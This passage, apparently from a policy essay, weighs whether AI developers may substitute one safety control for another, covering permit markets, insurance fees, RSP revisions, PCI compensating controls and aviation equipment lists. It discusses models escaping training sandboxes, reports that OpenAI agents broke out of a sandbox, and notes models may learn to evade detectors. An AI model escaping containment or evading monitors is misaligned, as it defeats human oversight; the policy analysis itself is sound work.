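A third developer, C, enters with 100 units of compute and a multiplier of 0.8. Under the cap, C needs 80 permits, which A and B must give up by training less or improving their safeguards, so the total hazard stays at 200. Under the credit programme, C needs no permits and earns 20 credits. If C sells them to B, B can let its multiplier rise to 1.6. The total hazard then rises to 60 + 160 + 80 = 300 even though all three developers comply, because the baseline limits only the average hazard per unit of compute, which stays at 1.0.

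This difference matters a great deal because the AI industry's use of compute is growing quickly. A safety credit that a developer earns by beating an industry standard is the second kind unless someone also fixes the total.

Bornstein and Bedi's own scheme shows how easily a cap can loosen. They want AI companies to use less energy and smaller companies to compete more easily, and they do not address catastrophic risk. Their allowances cover the electricity that companies use to run models for customers. They leave training out because they think a general cap on computation would harm research, so the half-sealed cluster would not need a single allowance. The governing body would give each company free allowances according to this formula:

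allowances = output × efficiency benchmark × assistance factor

Output is the number of computing operations the company performs, and the benchmark is the power an efficient company would need for each operation. The assistance factor lets the governing body reward a company or penalise it, for instance for breaking the rules the year before. The factor resembles Christoph's multiplier, except that it changes how many allowances a company receives instead of how many it owes. Since output has no ceiling, total allowances can grow with the industry, as credits can.

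Bornstein and Bedi prove that their scheme reduces computation, under simple assumptions. A company performs *x* operations at a cost of *a* each. More operations improve its model, but with diminishing returns, which the constant *k* describes. Left alone, the company chooses

*x* = (*k*/*a*)^(1/(*k*+1))

If each operation also uses up an allowance worth *b*, the company chooses

*x* = (*k*/(*a*+*b*))^(1/(*k*+1))

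The second figure is always smaller. When *k* = 1 and an allowance costs as much as the operation, the company performs 29% fewer operations.

The proof covers a single year and holds the company's allowance fixed. Over several years, the allowance formula encourages more computing, because a company that performs more operations now can receive more allowances later. If the company is more efficient than the benchmark, those extra allowances can exceed the ones it used up, and it could end up computing more than it would have with no scheme. A safety credit programme would have the same flaw. With a baseline of 1.0 and a multiplier of 0.6, A would earn 40 more credits for every 100 units of training it added, even though each addition raised total risk.

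A hard cap has the opposite limitation if its permits don't depend on safety. *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario that AI Futures Project offers as a recommendation, includes a cap on the production of computing hardware and robots. Governments auction the permits, companies trade them freely, and the public receives the revenue as a dividend. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) classes the plan as a tax on capital combined with a basic income, and notes that it would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax because companies pay before they build. The cap slows growth, but a careless company pays as much for a permit as a careful one.

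### Fees, bonds, auctions and rewards

Other proposals put a price on safety without creating permits. Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, argues that the threat of a lawsuit does too little to deter developers from risking disasters whose damages would exceed everything they own. Trout proposes that the government insure such disasters and charge developers a mandatory fee for each training run above a size threshold.

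To set the fee, a government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be and survey experts, including the developers, on how likely those disasters are. Trout proposes paying the experts using the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert gives an estimate and predicts what the others will answer, and an answer earns a bonus if it is more common than people predicted. If respondents expect 10% of the panel to answer "1 in 100" and 25% do, everyone who gave that answer earns a bonus. The method relies on people's tendency to think their own view is more common than others think it is. An expert's sincere answer therefore has the highest expected bonus, provided most other experts are sincere too.

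Developers have a reason to understate the danger. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee, filling most of the panel with independent experts, and fining collusion heavily. Part of the revenue would go to safety research, and the government would add more money to projects that attract more contributors.

Trout also describes a fee that was too crude. The American government set each nuclear plant's indemnity fee by multiplying its maximum power output by fixed factors, so an operator could lower the fee by designing a smaller plant, but not by running it more carefully. Compute permits without a multiplier would have the same defect. Trout's own proposed fee might too, since he recommends basing it on compute, and his sample survey question asks about any AI trained with a given amount. To reward better safeguards, the survey would also have to ask about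 individual developers.

AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes bringing in private investors through catastrophe bonds, which insurers already use for hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund and receive a yearly payment, called a coupon, from the developer. If a defined disaster occurs, the fund pays for the damage and the investors lose some or all of their money. The trigger could be a court award, a measurable event such as an AI acquiring resources without permission, or total losses across the industry. Part of the coupon would depend on an independent index of the developer's safety practices.

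The article assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of the fund each year and would demand four to six times that amount on top, which gives a coupon of 10% to 14%. If five developers each paid about $10 million a year, the fund could hold $350 million to $500 million.

These figures suggest a weak incentive. A developer with $100 million of cover would save $4 million a year if it improved its safety score enough to move from the top of that price range to the bottom. That is small next to the hundreds of millions a year that the article says leading developers already spend on safety research and compliance. The bond also moves part of the loss from the developer to investors, which could make the developer less careful. Much larger mandatory cover would strengthen the incentive, if investors were willing to supply it. AI Frontiers suggests that a lack of buyers for the bonds would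 be a sign that the risk may be higher than developers or regulators assumed.

*Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence* (Bornstein, Che and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers compete for a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval. Each developer submits a model to a regulator, which rejects any model below a required level of compliance. The regulator then pairs the remaining models at random and awards the premium to the developer of the better model in each pair. Developers spend money on compliance before they submit, and they cannot recover it if they lose.

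With only a minimum standard, a profit-seeking developer spends just enough to pass, but the premium gives it a reason to spend more. If the values developers place on the premium are spread evenly from zero to $500 million, the model's equations imply that a developer that values it at $400 million would spend $160 million more than the minimum. Bornstein and colleagues report about 20% more spending on compliance and 15% more participation with the premium than with a minimum standard alone.

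Those gains come from calculations with assumed valuations, and nobody has observed them in real companies. The paper's one experiment with trained models tested the assumption that compliance rises with spending. It measured how unequally image classifiers treated racial groups when identifying gender. As the share of minority faces in the training data rose from 5% to 50%, the average inequality score fell from 22.55 to 9.38. This supports the assumption for one kind of fairness but offers little guidance on what it costs to contain a capable model.

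Governments could also reward safety directly. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, proposes tax credits for safety research, a discount for customers who buy certified AI services, priority in government procurement, and a presidential medal. Arbel argues that such rewards influence even rich companies, because the rewards affect where the next team or cluster of chips goes. His example is OpenAI, which promised 20% of the computing power it had secured to a safety team that, by his account, received only 1% to 2%. He admits that officials would have trouble telling safety research from work that mainly makes models more capable. Ball (2025) instead proposes that developers that volunteer for certification by government-authorised private bodies be shielded from some lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models.

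| Proposal | What earns the benefit | Who sets the price | Can it replace a required control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted permits (Christoph) | Safeguards that lower the multiplier | The permit market, once the multipliers are fixed | Yes, if a developer only has to hold enough permits |
| Indemnity fee (Trout) | A lower estimated risk of disaster | A government agency, using expert surveys | No, the fee is not meant to replace regulation |
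| Catastrophe bonds (AI Frontiers) | A better score on the safety index | Investors, guided by the index | No, though cover could become a licence condition |
| Auction (Bornstein and colleagues) | More compliance than a rival | The regulator, which chooses the premium | Not below the minimum standard |
| Tax and procurement rewards (Arbel) | Safety research or certified products | The government | No, they complement mandates |
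| Liability protection (Ball) | Private certification | The law, which fixes the protection | It replaces some liability, not a control |

Unlike the other proposals, permits let a developer meet an obligation with someone else's safety work. The others mostly reward a developer for its own work and leave other requirements in place, but two of them could still let strong safety work in one area make up for weak work in another. The auction's minimum standard is a single score that may combine several measures, so a high mark on one could offset a low mark on another. Arbel's proposed benefits for leaders in safety include "streamlined regulatory compliance", which would amount to an offset if it meant fewer safeguards and not just less paperwork.

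### When helping the safer developer backfires

All these schemes lower costs for safer developers, but this may not reduce risk. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, used a mathematical model to test a version of the intuition that it would, and found that it often fails.

In the model, developers race to build a new AI system. Each buys compute and divides it between performance, which improves its chance of winning, and safety, which makes a disaster less likely. A disaster harms all of them. The odds that a developer avoids causing one are proportional to

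(compute spent on safety)^α × (compute spent on performance)^(−θβ)

Here α and β describe how well safety and performance respond to compute, and θ describes how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, doubling spending on both safety and performance cuts the odds of avoiding disaster by 16%. In that case, raising the price of compute for everyone makes the race safer. Among identical developers, this is true whenever θ is greater than α/β. The result supports permits, since any permit price makes compute more expensive.

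The effect is different when only one developer gets a better price, as would happen with risk-weighted permits. At $1.2 million per permit, the price in the earlier trade, A would pay $720,000 for permits per unit of compute and B would pay $1.68 million. Jensen and colleagues find that a small subsidy to one developer can make disaster more likely. Its rival falls behind and cuts back on safety to keep up, and the subsidised developer may not add enough safety to compensate. A very large subsidy makes disaster less likely, because the rival can no longer compete and the leader can concentrate on safety.

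The results also depend on what makes a developer safety-conscious. If it believes safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and only the winner of the race can cause a disaster, subsidising the safety-conscious developer is better. If the difference in beliefs is modest, the subsidy often reduces safety. If a developer is safety-conscious because it expects to lose more from a disaster, subsidising the *less* careful rival is better under many assumptions. The rival gains a lead and feels less pressure to compromise on safety, while the careful developer sacrifices less safety to catch up.

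These findings come from computer solutions at selected values of the model's parameters, not from a general proof or the behaviour of real companies. In the model, the subsidies are also unconditional and the rival faces no penalty for cutting corners. Under Christoph's proposal, if B weakened its safeguards, its multiplier would rise and it would have to buy more permits. The warning applies most directly to tax breaks or cheap compute for a favoured developer when nobody holds its competitors to a standard.

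### Putting a price on an offset

Any market that lets one kind of safety work substitute for another needs an exchange rate. One donor to AI safety charities estimated such a rate for customers, concluding that a person should donate 87 cents to cancel the harm of each dollar spent on a chatbot subscription.

The estimate treats AI companies' spending as harmful because it speeds up the development of dangerous systems. It assumes that a dollar of revenue adds perhaps $7 to a company's value and that companies raise 5% to 20% of their value from investors. At 10%, a dollar spent on a subscription leads to 70 cents of extra spending. The donor put total spending by AI companies in 2026 at $66 billion, so those 70 cents account for about one part in 94 billion of the harm. The last step is to multiply that share by the cost of cancelling all the harm.

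Nobody knows that cost. The donor guessed that 10 to 100 times the current budget of AI safety groups would be enough, and put that budget at $30 million to $100 million a year, so the cost could be anything from $300 million to $10 billion. With the other figures held fixed, the donation ranges from about a third of a cent to 11 cents. When every figure varies, the model gives a median of 6 cents and a mean of 87 cents, because a few extreme cases pull the mean up. A regulator who priced credits at the median would charge 6 cents for an offset that costs 87 cents on average in this model.

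## The case for controls that cannot be offset

Some critics of substitution would make certain controls compulsory. A developer that lacked one would have to stop until it added the missing control, however good its other safeguards were. These critics can accept that total risk is what matters, but they doubt that a company can measure it well enough to allow more risk from one route to catastrophe in return for less from another. They also doubt that its managers would make that trade honestly with a launch date approaching.

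### If-then commitments

AI developers know this position best as the *if-then commitment*. A developer promises to have certain protections in place if a model has a certain dangerous capability, and to delay deployment or development if those protections are not ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign-policy think tank.

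Karnofsky's main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The "if" is a tripwire, reached when the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing such a weapon. From then on, the developer may deploy the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and may store it only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should not deploy the model or even keep a copy. Because tests are imprecise, the developer can leave a buffer by acting when a model seems close to the tripwire.

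Karnofsky's version forbids offsets between pathways but allows substitution within one. The developer must meet both conditions, so better filters cannot make up for less secure storage. It can still choose how to meet each one. To keep users from getting dangerous advice, for example, it can train the model to refuse, monitor requests or try to remove the knowledge from the model. A red team (testers who play the attacker) then checks whether the protection holds.

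*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned American policy proposal from November, would give companies less choice. Government agencies, including NIST and the Department of Energy's laboratories, would define hazard levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and set the required safeguards for each level. This system would be based on the hazard categories of nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels of laboratories. Federal examiners stationed inside the companies would test whether the safeguards matched each model's risk. The proposal is not a bill, and it leaves open whether a company could ask to replace a required safeguard with another.

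Many campaigners also want the government to set the requirements. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and allied groups, including Consumer Reports and Public Citizen, urged Senate leaders to give the government, not AI companies, the power to set binding standards. They wrote that neither the public nor lawmakers can tell whether companies follow even their own commitments. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by December Congress had three serious proposals to create a regulator with the power to block dangerous models. None is law. Such a regulator could still accept an argument about combined risk, so the power to block models would not by itself guarantee a fixed list of controls.

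### Three routes to harm

Controls against weight theft, misuse by customers and unauthorised action by the model only partly overlap. The ratings below are rough judgements of how much each control helps when it works as intended.

| Control | Theft of weights | Misuse by customers | Unauthorised action by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypted weights that few staff can reach | Strong | None | Partial |
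| Network barrier around the training cluster | Partial | None | Strong |
| Filters on requests and answers | None | Strong | Partial |
| Vetting of customers | None | Strong | None |
| Training the model to refuse harmful requests | None | Partial | Partial |
| Monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions | None | Partial | Strong |

A developer with poorly protected weights could double its spending on the last four controls without making theft any harder. Theft also defeats those controls, because a thief can run the model on other computers without filters, vetting or monitoring, and can train it to stop refusing. In 2024, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* justified protecting weights on the grounds that their release may let people remove any safeguard trained into the model or deployed with it.

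Even without this effect, a surplus on one pathway can remove no more than the risk that remains on that pathway, which is little if the developer already meets the requirements there. Suppose that a developer that meets every requirement has $1 million of residual risk a year on each of three pathways. If weak protection of the weights then raises the risk from theft to $10 million, the total rises from $3 million to $12 million. Perfect filters and perfect monitoring would eliminate the risk on the other two pathways, but the total would still be $10 million.

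If misuse instead carried $20 million of risk, halving it would more than cover the gap. But the developer would then be claiming credit for misuse controls it should already have had. Someone who cares only about total risk would still accept the trade. The differences between pathways therefore limit what offsets can achieve, but they don't rule offsets out.

Published frameworks mostly keep the pathways separate. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* treats model weight security and deployment safeguards as separate components. The Future of Life Institute's (2025) analysis of company frameworks lists security controls, misuse safeguards and misalignment safeguards as separate requirements for models with what OpenAI calls "High" capability.

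Protection against theft may be where the leading developers fall shortest. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* relays a Financial Times report from December 2026 that places OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below the third of RAND's five security levels. The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it. If the report is right, both companies are below the level that Anthropic recommends to the whole industry for AI that can automate research. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* suggests that Congress could make companies protect their model weights from theft before they train more powerful models. Under such a law, a company could not make up for weak protection against theft by doing other safety work.

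### A line that is harder to argue away

The developer with the half-sealed cluster faced an estimated $10 million of residual risk a year with partial isolation and ordinary monitoring, against $1 million with complete isolation. Its staff got the estimate by multiplying four uncertain numbers: the attempts per year, the chance that isolation fails, the chance that monitoring fails and the harm per incident. Suppose the managers halve each number, and an honest expert could defend each lower figure. The estimate falls sixteenfold, to $625,000. Partial isolation now looks safer than complete isolation, unless the managers also halve the same numbers in the estimate for complete isolation.

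A rule that no connection may leave the cluster gives managers much less discretion. An engineer can check compliance by listing the open connections, and a manager who wants to start early has to ask for an exception instead of a more favorable estimate. Whoever grants the exception has to take responsibility for breaking the rule.

OpenAI imposed a control of this kind in August 2026, after its models had broken out of their sandbox. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, said that staff could not proceed with their workloads until the training runs met the new requirements, and that this would last "as long as it takes". In a post on version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic describes its early requirements as a "forcing function". It built more accurate filters against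 requests for help with weapons to meet its ASL-3 standard, which it activated in May 2025. This is Anthropic's own account, and nobody knows how good the filters would have been without the requirement.

A fixed requirement can also shift the argument to whether a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic found that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high either. The company supported a long laboratory trial, but its results were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic says it adopted the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but a company under more pressure could have used the same ambiguity to avoid them.

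The October 2024 LessWrong forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* judges Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy by what the forum's users call the "LeCun test". The name refers to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who doubts that advanced AI poses the dangers the policy addresses. The test asks whether the policy would still be enough if a company run by sceptics adopted it. The post argues that the new version fails because it replaced specific safeguards with something closer to a safety case and left the decision largely to two executives. A fixed rule does better on this test, but only if an outsider can check both the threshold and the safeguard.

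### Trades that nobody can reverse

A regulator who lets developers trade one control against another would get almost no warning from experience that the exchange rate was wrong if the controls guard against rare catastrophes. With pollutants, the regulator can measure the damage from a wrong rate and correct it the following year. Suppose a developer weakens one control in exchange for strengthening another, believing that the pathway it guards now carries a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe each year, when the true figure is 1 in 100. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe would be about 99% at the rate the developer believes and about 90% at the true rate. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the trade was sound, and the first clear evidence of the mistake could be a catastrophe.

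The theft of model weights cannot be undone, even if no one has yet used the model for harm, because the owner cannot retrieve every copy. A developer can usually patch a flaw in a filter, but the patch comes too late if a user has already obtained the design of a weapon. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI also considers whether harm can be undone, giving priority to capabilities whose risks are plausible, measurable, severe, new, and "instantaneous or irremediable".

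But refusing every trade treats the protected control as worth more than any amount of safety elsewhere. If a company could halve the chance of a pandemic by moving engineers off work that would slightly improve its defences against theft, refusing to move them could lead to an irreversible disaster. Irreversibility is therefore a good reason to weaken a control against catastrophe only when the benefit exceeds the loss by a wide margin, but it does not settle which controls deserve that protection.

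### Anthropic's promise to pause

The best-known promise of this kind was Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company dropped this commitment in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, reports that Karnofsky, who led the policy's rewrite, acknowledged that the biggest change was the move away from an implied promise to pause unilaterally.

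Anthropic kept its ASL-3 protections. It turned some of its requirements for more capable models, including protection against theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also added regular Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals. One goal is to keep central records of all critical development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. Anthropic promises to grade its progress publicly but does not treat the goals as hard commitments.

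Anthropic blames a collective-action problem in which, if it stopped alone, less careful competitors would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. It adds that unclear thresholds had weakened its case for wider action, that American politics had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements. RAND, for instance, describes its top security level as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the later levels loosely enough to make compliance easy, but it thought this would go against the purpose of the policy.

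Williams and Freund, who write for GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, set out several objections:

- Anthropic is now more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking a promise to pause would have cost it more reputation than publishing a worrying report.
- Some people had believed the promise was binding and now trust the company less.
- Other developers may weaken their own commitments without adding any transparency.
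- Anthropic still largely marks its own work, and could have promised more, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

They also argued that a company that blames a collective-action problem should push harder for regulation. Anthropic has since done more of this. In June it proposed fines that rise with repeated violations, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight*. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that the company later shared with members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if officials could foresee it soon causing over $1 billion of damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the Department of Commerce would have to persuade a federal judge. The bill would also bind Anthropic's largest competitors,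 which answers part of the objection. However, its threshold for blocking a model is based on expected harm and does not make any particular control compulsory.

Williams and Freund nevertheless came to view the revision more favourably. They saw three choices for Anthropic. It could keep the promise, pause and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use an existing exception in the policy, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise, explain why and offer something else. They preferred the last because they think honesty about constraints is better than a commitment that a company will not follow. GovAI itself takes no position.

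Their comparison depends on their earlier forecast that Anthropic was unlikely to pause. Later events in 2026 make that forecast look less certain. OpenAI held back workloads for its most capable model until they met a new security standard, and Anthropic postponed a training run by two months, partly to protect its weights better. So developers do sometimes stop, at least for a few weeks or months when they know what they have to fix. But Anthropic's old promise could have required a pause of unknown length, to build protections that it might never have been able to build alone.

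Honesty also does not make the replacement equivalent. Williams and Freund write that the reports and the roadmap help compensate for the lost promise to pause. This is a weak offset in terms of risk pathways, because a pause keeps a dangerous model from acting or reaching customers, while a report reduces the danger only if someone responds to it. Williams and Freund concede that a report of unacceptably high risk would not provoke the reaction that a pause would.

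### When a competitor has weaker safeguards

Anthropic's promise had an exception from the start. The 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen restrictions substantially in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, if AI could help prevent it. In October 2024 the company widened the exception, saying it might lower its required safeguards if another developer reached a dangerous threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections. It reasoned that it would then add little to the risk, and promised to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act. *Towards Enforceable Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* calls the provision "worrisome", though perhaps understandable given competition. OpenAI's framework has a similar clause, but requires OpenAI's safeguards to remain more protective than the competitor's.

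The wider exception involves no offset, because nobody reduces any risk to balance the increase. Suppose ten developers each create a 1-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe a year, or about 10 in 1,000 together. If one of them drops a safeguard and doubles its own risk, the total rises to about 11 in 1,000. That developer can truthfully say it added only a tenth to the existing risk. The increase looks small because of the risk its competitors create, which doesn't make its own model any safer. If the other nine also double their risk, the total reaches about 20 in 1,000.

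The 2023 exception had a different logic. If faster work by a careful company would stop a reckless state from causing a catastrophe, the company would be accepting more risk of its own to remove a larger one. That is an offset, although a very uncertain one. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* draws a similar distinction. It says that if a careful developer has to win a race to make the world safer, it should be willing to take substantial risks, and that this reasoning doesn't depend on the developer adding only a little risk. But it also says such a company should be frank about the danger, for instance by publishing the number of deaths it expects to cause each year.

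Anthropic argued in 2026 that others will continue anyway and that staying at the frontier allows it to do valuable safety research. The first claim supports a lower requirement, while the second could support an offset, but only with evidence of how much the research reduces risk and when.

### Rules that go out of date or collapse

Supporters of flexibility reply that fixed rules become outdated, as Anthropic's testing schedule did. This is a good objection to rules that prescribe a particular technique, but a weaker one to Karnofsky's version, in which the developer must keep terrorists from obtaining the weights but can change its methods as attacks improve. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticised Anthropic for abandoning specific security measures, but its author came to a similar view in the discussion below the post, accepting that nobody yet knew which measures would be best and that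 committing to specific ones would waste resources. The author concluded that a more general commitment would be enough, but that a strong version needs outside auditors.

The other objection is that a company under pressure will abandon a rigid rule when it might have kept a flexible one. Anthropic's revision only partly supports this. The company kept the protections it had already built at reasonable cost and gave up requirements it had never fully defined or might have been unable to meet alone. On this evidence, a company is more likely to keep a fixed rule if it has already shown that it can comply. One case cannot establish the pattern, but it suggests writing fewer, more achievable rules.

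Openly dropping a promise also has an advantage over gradually weakening it. When Anthropic dropped its promise in February 2026, everyone could see the change and critics could argue about it. A long series of substitutions, each justified by a favourable estimate, might have lowered protection just as far without any public decision. A law would go further than a company's promise because it would remove the fear of being the only company to stop, but legislators would have to choose the rules, and a bad rule would be harder to correct than a bad company policy.

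### Which controls should be fixed

The case for controls that cannot be offset is strongest for protecting the weights of models that could help cause a catastrophe. Filters and monitoring do not stop someone who steals the weights, a company cannot undo the theft, and postponing a security upgrade may cause no visible harm for years. Any compulsory security level should still be one that companies can reach. Requiring RAND's highest level today would effectively ban such models, and people who want a ban should argue for it directly.

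The case is less clear for isolation during training. When the danger is a model breaking out, monitoring and isolation act on the same pathway, so the difference between pathways does not rule out replacing isolation with monitoring. The other two arguments still apply if an escaped model could do irreversible damage, because the swap would depend on monitoring's miss rate, which is uncertain and which managers have reason to underestimate. OpenAI now regards training without live internet access as the responsible approach, but bases this on the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security. Such a rule could reasonably be strict today and looser later.

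For most customer misuse, it is enough to fix the required result, because engineers can compare two sets of filters directly and the developer can repair many failures quickly. For weapons of mass destruction, the developer needs a strict limit on the help users can obtain, but can still choose how to enforce it. The three arguments give little support for freezing the test schedule, the report format or the choice of detector, since a mistake in any of these is usually easy to correct.

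If the model trained in the half-sealed cluster would be dangerous in the wrong hands, the managers should not start training until they have closed every connection a thief could use, however good their monitoring is. Connections that create only a risk of the model escaping are harder to judge. If the model is weak, closer monitoring might be enough in place of the barrier, but if it could break into other companies' computers, these arguments favour waiting the three months.

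## The case for temporary substitutes under strict conditions

The managers of the half-sealed cluster could also ask to use monitoring in place of isolation for at most three months. People who hold this middle view expect that a developer will sometimes lack a control it needs, and they want firm rules for that period. They would allow a substitute only if it addresses the same risk as the missing control, goes beyond what the developer already has to do, and expires. The developer must also put the substitute in writing and have someone other than its proposer approve it.

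Nobody knows whether monitoring protects as well as isolation, and the last condition, an expiry date, limits the harm if it doesn't. In the invented figures, closer monitoring was supposed to hold incidents to 0.2 a year, but catching all fifty staged attempts could not rule out a rate of nearly 0.6. The extra 0.4 a year would add 0.1 incidents over three months but two over five years. The estimate also becomes less reliable over time, because the model keeps learning during training and may get better at avoiding the detectors.

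### The payment-card worksheet

Companies that handle card payments follow PCI DSS, a security standard from the PCI Security Standards Council, which the major card networks founded. The current version, *PCI DSS v4.0.1* (2025), has an appendix on compensating controls and another with a worksheet that a company must fill in for each compensating control it uses.

Suppose a retailer's card-processing server has a known security flaw. The standard requires the retailer to install a patch, but the manufacturer has not released one yet. The retailer could fill in the six fields as follows.

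| Field | What the company must explain | The retailer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Constraints | Why it cannot meet the original requirement | No patch exists |
| 2. Definition of compensating controls | What it will do instead, and how this deals with the original aim and any added risk | Move the server to a separate part of the network, let only two other machines connect to it, and watch that traffic for attacks |
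| 3. Objective | What the original control was for, and what the substitute achieves | The patch would remove the flaw; the substitute keeps attackers from reaching it |
| 4. Identified risk | What new risk the missing control creates | An attacker who takes over one of the two machines can still use the flaw |
| 5. Validation | How it tested the substitute | Testers tried to reach the server from the rest of the network and failed |
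| 6. Maintenance | How it will keep the substitute working | An engineer checks the connection rules every week |

The first field excludes many requests. WithPCI's *Appendix C Compensating Controls Worksheet*, an online copy of the form, allows only companies with "legitimate and documented technological or business constraints" to consider a compensating control. In the presentation *All About INFI*, O'Connor and Bloomfield, two of the council's managers, warn that convenience meant to please customers is not a constraint and that poor planning is not a valid reason.

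A substitute must also go "above and beyond" the rest of the standard. As WithPCI reproduces the rule, a company cannot count a measure as a compensating control if the standard already requires it for the item under review. For example, a company that sends administrators' passwords over its network unencrypted can't compensate by making them long, because the standard already requires long passwords. Long passwords also wouldn't help, since an eavesdropper can read them as easily as short ones. The company may, however, count a measure that the standard requires only for other systems, if it extends that measure to the system under review.

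The ban on double counting follows from the calculation of residual risk. The cluster was already required to have ordinary monitoring, so if the managers left the isolation unfinished and counted that monitoring as the substitute, they would have added nothing. They can claim credit only for improving the monitoring so that it misses 1 escape in 50 instead of 1 in 5. Chemical plants apply a related rule when they count layers of protection.

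The company designs the substitute, but an assessor decides whether it is good enough. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* adds that an assessor who helped design or implement a control may not assess it. The standard sets no expiry date, but assessors must re-examine each compensating control at the yearly assessment. A retailer can therefore keep one as long as it passes and the constraint remains.

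The standard also has a "customized approach", which lets a company meet a requirement's objective in another way even when no constraint prevents it from following the requirement as written. This comes close to judging safeguards by their results. Forvis Mazars' *PCI DSS* (2026) reports that companies often confuse this approach with compensating controls. An AI developer that writes its own requirements as outcomes could just as easily make the same mistake, by describing a safeguard it has failed to finish as a different way of reaching the same result.

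AI developers could easily adopt the worksheet, but the assessor's job would be harder to copy where a developer's own rules never specified the missing control.

### Flying with a broken part

Airlines use substitutes that expire. In principle, everything installed on an airliner must work before takeoff, but a modern aircraft has so many parts, including backups, that strictly enforcing this rule would ground safe aircraft every day. Each airline therefore keeps a *minimum equipment list* for each type of aircraft it flies, which sets out what may be broken at departure and what precautions are required.

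In the United States, the FAA first approves a master list for the aircraft type. The airline then writes its own version, which may be stricter but not looser, and the FAA approves that too. When a part fails, mechanics and pilots look it up in the airline's list. If the part is needed for airworthiness and isn't on the list, the aircraft stays on the ground.

For example, many airliners are allowed to fly with one broken thrust reverser, a device that directs an engine's thrust forwards to help slow the aircraft after landing. Mechanics must first lock it closed so it can't open in flight, and the pilots must allow for the lost braking. Staff record the fault and mark the controls so the next crew knows about it.

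The list also gives each item a repair category, which sets the deadline:

| Category | Time allowed for repair |
|---|---|
| A | Whatever the list states for that item |
| B | 3 days |
| C | 10 days |
| D | 120 days |

For categories B to D, the repair deadline is counted in calendar days, starting the day after someone records the fault. The FAA can authorise an airline to extend the three-day and ten-day limits, but once the time runs out, the aircraft may not fly until mechanics repair the part. Airlines must also consider how several broken items might interact, since faults that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable in combination. A captain can refuse an aircraft even if the list allows it to fly.

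This system is strict because the FAA and the airline settle the precautions and the deadline before anything breaks, when no passengers are waiting at the gate. A developer could do the same by listing, before a training run, which safeguards may be out of service, for how long, and what staff must do in the meantime. Such a list would work well for a detector that fails overnight but badly for the half-sealed cluster, because the developer's engineers are building something for the first time and may be wrong about the three months. An airline is restoring a part that has worked before, and it knows roughly how long the repair takes.

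### Anthropic's interim measures

AI developers have written similar provisions. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect in May 2025, and the company has since replaced it. If a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards but the company could not put them in place immediately, section 6.2 allowed the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve interim measures that were faster or simpler to implement, provided they gave "the same level of assurance" as the relevant ASL-3 standard.

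Anthropic gave four examples of temporary substitutes. To protect a model in use, it might block some of the model's responses, switch to a less capable model in a particular domain, or make its automated monitoring more sensitive. To protect the weights, it might store them in a single-purpose, isolated network that meets the ASL-3 standard. Only one of these measures relies on closer monitoring. Blocking responses and switching models reduce what users can get from the system, and the isolated network applies the required protection to a smaller system. These three are safer than the managers' proposal because an engineer can more easily confirm that a response is blocked or a network is closed than estimate how many attacks a detector will miss.

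If interim measures could not reduce the risk enough, Anthropic would replace the model with a weaker one or, if the problem was security, delete the weights. It expected to need these steps rarely. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable as the one that required ASL-3 security until that security was in place. The training clause included no interim alternative, so the developer with the half-sealed cluster could not easily have used section 6.2 to start training a more capable model.

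The policy met the condition of equivalence well and the other four less well. The two executives who approved a measure also made the decisions on deployment. They had to share their plan with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, but did not need the consent of either. Section 6.2 set no deadline, so the measures could stay until the full safeguards were ready, and it did not require Anthropic to publish them. Where several options met the safety criteria, the company would choose the one that changed least for customers. This is reasonable, but it gives customers little reason to complain if the full safeguards are delayed.

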